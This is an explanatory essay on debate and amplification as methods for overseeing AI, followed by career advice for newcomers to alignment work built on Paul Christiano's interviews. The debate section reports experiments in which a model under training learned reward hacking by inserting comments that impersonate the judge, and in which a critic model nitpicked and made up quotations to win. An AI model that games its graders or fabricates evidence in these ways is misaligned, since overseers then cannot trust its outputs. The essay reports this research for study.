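| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

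The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the drop for Gemma, a small open model, is too large to be explained by chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already. They also suspect that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large, but they did not test this by varying the gap directly.

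### Debate with AI as the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what makes debate useful to an AI judge. In five pairings, a stronger model solved coding or logic problems and a weaker one judged whether its answers were correct. A critic, another instance of the stronger model, could agree or disagree with each answer. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In three pairings, debate raised that score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence of its answer. It made no difference in the other two.

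Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. A good critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the code fails. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This means debate can be run with less computation, but it gives little support to the idea that long debates let a judge assess answers to much harder questions.

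These experiments tested debate between models that were already trained. Christiano wanted to use debate in training, which is riskier because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge reads a solution and decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the model being trained also plays a critic. The solver's reward is the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.

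Under ordinary AI feedback, the model soon learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting the grader's errors. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the model kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

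The critic's behaviour supports Christiano's doubt about whether honest argument wins. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by persuading the judge with very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training with current models. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating the solver and learned to nitpick anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply then brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, so extra rounds can help in training even if they added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Another team trained debaters on easier problems and saw accuracy rise while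 reward hacking got worse.

It is also unclear how far these methods scale. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Engels, Baek and others tested oversight in four games. At a given difference in skill between overseer and AI, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it became less likely to succeed in all four games as the overseen AI grew stronger.

Elasky and colleagues say developers still rely heavily on ratings from human experts and language models for tasks whose results a program can't check, such as creative writing or designing experiments. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for developers to use each generation of model to judge the next. That resembles amplification in that AI helps oversee its successor. But Christiano intended the overseer to be a team smarter than the AI in training, while a previous-generation model judging alone would be weaker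 than the AI it judges.

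## Should a newcomer choose engineering, theory or independent thinking?

Work on amplification and debate requires programmers, theorists and people who can run experiments with human judges. Christiano wanted more of all three when Wiblin asked him what listeners could do in 80,000 Hours' 2018 interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He agreed with earlier guests who had recommended machine learning and policy, so he spent much of his answer on routes they were unlikely to mention. He did not rank the routes. A year later, in the interview published by Wiblin and Harris, he said ranking them in the abstract was very hard because people are good at different things.

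### Engineering

Christiano said that most people at OpenAI, which then had about 60 full-time staff, fell somewhere between pure research and pure engineering. Even the most research-minded members of the safety team spent much of their time getting experiments set up and working. The team therefore had plenty of room for good engineers who had never done machine learning research, if they were willing to spend some months learning the field. It was looking for people who were already exceptional machine learning engineers, or exceptional engineers who had shown they could learn machine learning.

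Christiano thought the most important question was still the conceptual one of whether amplification and debate are a good idea at all. But he wanted the team to build systems while it worked on that question. An experiment can show that a scheme fails even though it looks fine on paper, and it can help theorists understand the scheme better. A correct theory is also of little use unless some team knows how to apply it to the most advanced models.

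Daniel Ziegler's case shows how short the retraining could be. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) recounts that he went on leave from a machine learning doctorate at Stanford after two weeks and later spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate read one or two papers a day from a list of about 50 important ones on deep reinforcement learning. He also tried to reproduce the results of a few, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. OpenAI hired him as a research engineer on its safety team, and MIRI also offered him a job.

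Ziegler already had years of other training before the six weeks. He had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data, and Stanford had admitted him with almost no machine learning experience. His case shows that an excellent computer scientist can learn a neighbouring field quickly, but it is weak evidence about the average programmer. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Google Brain who joined him on the podcast, also limited the advice to "right now, in 2018". She said some safety problems were ready for engineers, while others had no agreed methods yet and needed a different kind of work.

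Ziegler had left Stanford partly because he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make much difference. He didn't need one as an engineer, because he could help carry out someone else's. He compared the groups working on safety, decided that OpenAI's approach was the most promising and joined the work on it. This is an advantage of engineering for newcomers, who can contribute before they have an original idea.

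### Theory and experiments with people

Computer scientists who disliked machine learning could still work on factored cognition. They could study which tasks people can split into pieces, what happens when simple software takes over some of the steps, and how the people working on the pieces should coordinate. Ought was looking for software engineers and researchers interested in programming languages. Philosophers could study when a debate leads to the truth, which requires technical care but not necessarily numbers.

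Amplification and debate also need many human judgements, so someone has to study how people behave as judges and how to collect their answers cheaply. Christiano thought machine learning researchers were not very good at this. In 2018 he wasn't sure the time was right for large experiments. By the 2019 interview, OpenAI had advertised for a social scientist and hired one, who was about to start. Newcomers could therefore enter the field this way, though one post doesn't mean there were many openings.

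Christiano's favourite problem in moral philosophy was which AI systems would be good successors to humanity even if they didn't share human values. Suppose people could simulate a planet just like the early Earth and let evolution run. The creatures that evolved would have different values from ours, but the same kind of process would have produced them. Someone who didn't know which of the two species they would belong to would have no obvious reason to favour humans. If philosophers could work out which unaligned AIs would be good successors, humanity would have a fallback in case alignment failed.

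Nobody can rerun evolution that faithfully, and Christiano offered the example only to show that such an AI could exist. He was also "kind of scared" of the topic. Developers can train AI systems to seem sympathetic, so they might plead eloquently for rights and property while wanting "random garbage". He hoped people would work out the answer before the question became political. In 2019 he estimated that handing the universe to some random AI would be about half as bad as extinction.

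Christiano was less enthusiastic about most other mathematics and computer science. He agreed that such work often turns out to be useful somehow, but someone who wants safety methods to arrive before dangerous AI needs a reason to expect the work to help safety in particular.

### New proposals or existing ones?

A newcomer could also try to understand the whole problem better and look for a solution other than amplification or debate. Christiano valued this work, but he had spent a lot of time on alternatives and liked them less, so he was more excited about pursuing the existing proposals. His preference is a better guide for him than for a newcomer, because he may have missed approaches that would only occur to someone who thinks differently.

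Christiano had run an open call for people working on alignment outside any organisation, which funded three or four of them, and he was funding a prize for alignment research. He wanted anyone capable of reasonable work to be able to do it easily, including people who disagreed with the existing groups and people who needed time to find out whether the field suited them.

Christiano cared a lot about which theoretical questions people chose. MIRI's research on rational agents was somewhat relevant to his own questions, such as whether a team of aligned agents stays aligned. But he guessed that its researchers would be several times more effective at answering those questions if they worked on them directly.

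Christiano himself left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held that spring, he said he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked to had also left, which gave him less reason to stay. He thought he had about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as though it should align powerful systems. Most people around him thought this was unlikely but were glad he was trying.

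He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied work. Developers might fail at alignment simply because they do a poor job when time is short, and he thought the best protection was to have teams with practice on the best current models. If alignment turned out to need big new ideas, those teams would have to test and adopt them.

In 2021, Christiano advised junior researchers to combine the routes. He told them to learn machine learning reasonably well, read almost everything public about alignment and form their own views on the main questions. He also told them to make one small piece of progress by themselves, for example by replicating a paper and adding something to it, or by taking a theoretical discussion one step further, which would help them find a mentor. He had spent three to six months teaching himself machine learning and recommended something similar, but advised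 against detours into more distant fields.

### Where to work

Where a newcomer should work depends on whether they want to research how to build aligned AI or make sure that a particular AI project uses what researchers have learned. Safety teams do both. A researcher needs colleagues who are good at machine learning but doesn't have to work at the leading company. To affect how a powerful system turns out, a newcomer has to be inside the project that builds it. Christiano saw no other realistic way for society's knowledge of alignment to reach that system.

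In 2018, Christiano thought safety researchers didn't need to guess which company would build powerful AI first. They could join any plausible company, then gather at the most dangerous projects once powerful AI was a couple of years away, when he hoped companies would be competing to hire them. By his latest forecasts, powerful AI is now that close, so a newcomer who wants to influence the most powerful systems has little time to build a career elsewhere first.

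When Wiblin asked Christiano to compare OpenAI with DeepMind, he had no strong view and told people to consider where they wanted to live and whom they wanted to work with. He was also relaxed about new groups devoted to alignment, but warier of new companies developing AI, because safety agreements are harder to reach with more developers.

Many people who want an alignment job can't get one. Wiblin suggested in 2019 that they take an ordinary machine learning job, learn as much as possible and switch later. Christiano thought this was basically right, although he expected the work to do about as much harm as good. He said he would accept AI arriving sooner if the field had twice as many people and half of them cared about the long-term future. Wiblin worried that people would get stuck in such jobs and persuade themselves that the work was useful, and Christiano agreed this was a danger.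 The advice also assumes that speeding up AI is roughly neutral, which Christiano's 2026 proposal for a pause calls into question.

Christiano advised listeners who couldn't decide between his approach and MIRI's to do what they were comparatively good at, and to favour work that would teach them a lot in the short term and give them flexible skills. He didn't think being agnostic was unreasonable, and thought that someone who gave some weight to each camp's most confident claims would probably be more accurate than any one camp.

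### Security as a way in

Quite a few listeners had asked whether they should go into computer security. Christiano did not think protecting ordinary computers was especially important for alignment. He compared hacking to other kinds of conflict, which are bad but not the core of the problem. He argued that AI systems that represent people's interests can help defend them, and that without such systems, stolen computers will be only one of many ways for things to go wrong.

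He was much keener on the security of machine learning systems themselves. Suppose an AI assistant does your shopping, and its idea of a good purchase is slightly wrong. Normally this costs you a little money now and then. But a thousand other people would like the assistant to send them your money, and any of them who discovers the flaw can exploit it with an offer designed for that purpose. Similarly, if the assistant's idea of privacy is slightly wrong, an attacker could look for a way to extract your data that the assistant doesn't count as a leak.

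Attackers therefore turn small errors in an AI's goals into large losses. They also find rare failures long before those would occur by chance. Christiano expected most alignment problems to appear first as security problems, which made security a natural field for studying them. In 2021 he still wanted more theoretical work on verifying neural networks, and a serious attempt at defending image classifiers against attackers who can choose almost any picture.

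If companies are going to slow down, conventional security matters more than Christiano's 2018 advice suggests, as his own 2026 argument about theft implies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went further than that advice on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2023 (episode #158). His plan for reducing the risk from AI included information security alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and building an AI company that is both careful and successful.

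### Could a newcomer do harm?

Wiblin also asked whether someone could be better suited to the field than 99% of people and still do more harm than good. Christiano answered that the safety field's relations with the rest of machine learning were delicate. Outsiders were giving money and attention to safety, sometimes for confused reasons, and many researchers were on the defensive, so he thought newcomers should be respectful. But he would be "very surprised" if someone who cared about this and behaved sensibly did harm on balance.

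In 2019 he added that if nobody else is willing to do something, a person who wants to do it should take that as a warning and talk to those who decided against it. He had less sympathy for people who kept quiet about how the world should respond if alignment proved hard, because he thought the benefits of discussing that openly outweighed the risks.

By 2021 Christiano could list several ways his research might have done harm, by crowding out better researchers, convincing people of false things, making irresponsible projects look respectable or bringing dangerous AI closer. Even so, he thought people seriously trying to do good should worry more about making no difference than about doing harm. He reasoned that even if he worked full time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the effort to align it.

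One reader objected that people who understand where AI is going better than most of the field might speed up its development far out of proportion to their numbers. Christiano's own career lends this objection some support. The work he was most proud of included making reinforcement learning from human feedback more practical, a method companies later used to turn language models into popular chatbots. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* gives the danger more weight than he did in 2018. It lists "some risk of doing harm" as the path's most important downside, partly because researchers disagree about which approaches help.

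### The choice in 2026

The guide's advice on entering the field is otherwise close to Christiano's, although its figures and hiring tests date from around 2022 and 2023. It encourages strong software engineers to apply for experimental research jobs even if they have no machine learning background. Google DeepMind's rough test for a research engineer was whether the person could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours. At 40 hours a week, 300 hours is about seven and a half weeks, not far from Ziegler's six. An Anthropic hiring manager wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

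80,000 Hours is more cautious about the chances of getting a job. It warns that a shortage of managers makes these jobs hard to get, and that some people need several years to prepare. Theory has fewer openings, and the Alignment Research Center was one of the few organisations hiring for it. The guide also distinguishes contributors, who carry out research, from leads, who propose and direct projects. It says leads are probably more valuable, but most of them have a doctorate.

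Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, was more encouraging when he returned to the podcast in 2025 (episode #226). He said that safety work used to be mostly theorising and trying to persuade people to care, but that there were now many concrete projects with clear goals. If so, newcomers have less need to invent their own research programme. But AI systems can now do much of the work on a well-defined project, so newcomers also face competition that Ziegler did not.

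Engineering skill may therefore become less scarce than the ability to choose a promising experiment and notice when its result is wrong. This is a conjecture, and AI may soon improve at those tasks too. Even if it is right, newcomers will still need engineering. Christiano's spectrum implies that people learn research judgement largely by running experiments and finding out why they fail, and someone who has never done that work will struggle to spot errors in an AI agent's report.

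A newcomer today therefore has good reason to learn enough engineering to direct AI agents and check their work, but perhaps less reason than Ziegler had to aim for a job implementing other people's ideas. A doctorate is a harder choice because it remains the usual way to become a research lead but takes years. Wiblin and Harris estimated that Ziegler's might have taken six, and at that length one begun now would finish in 2032. Anyone who takes Christiano's current forecasts seriously should prefer preparation that takes months.
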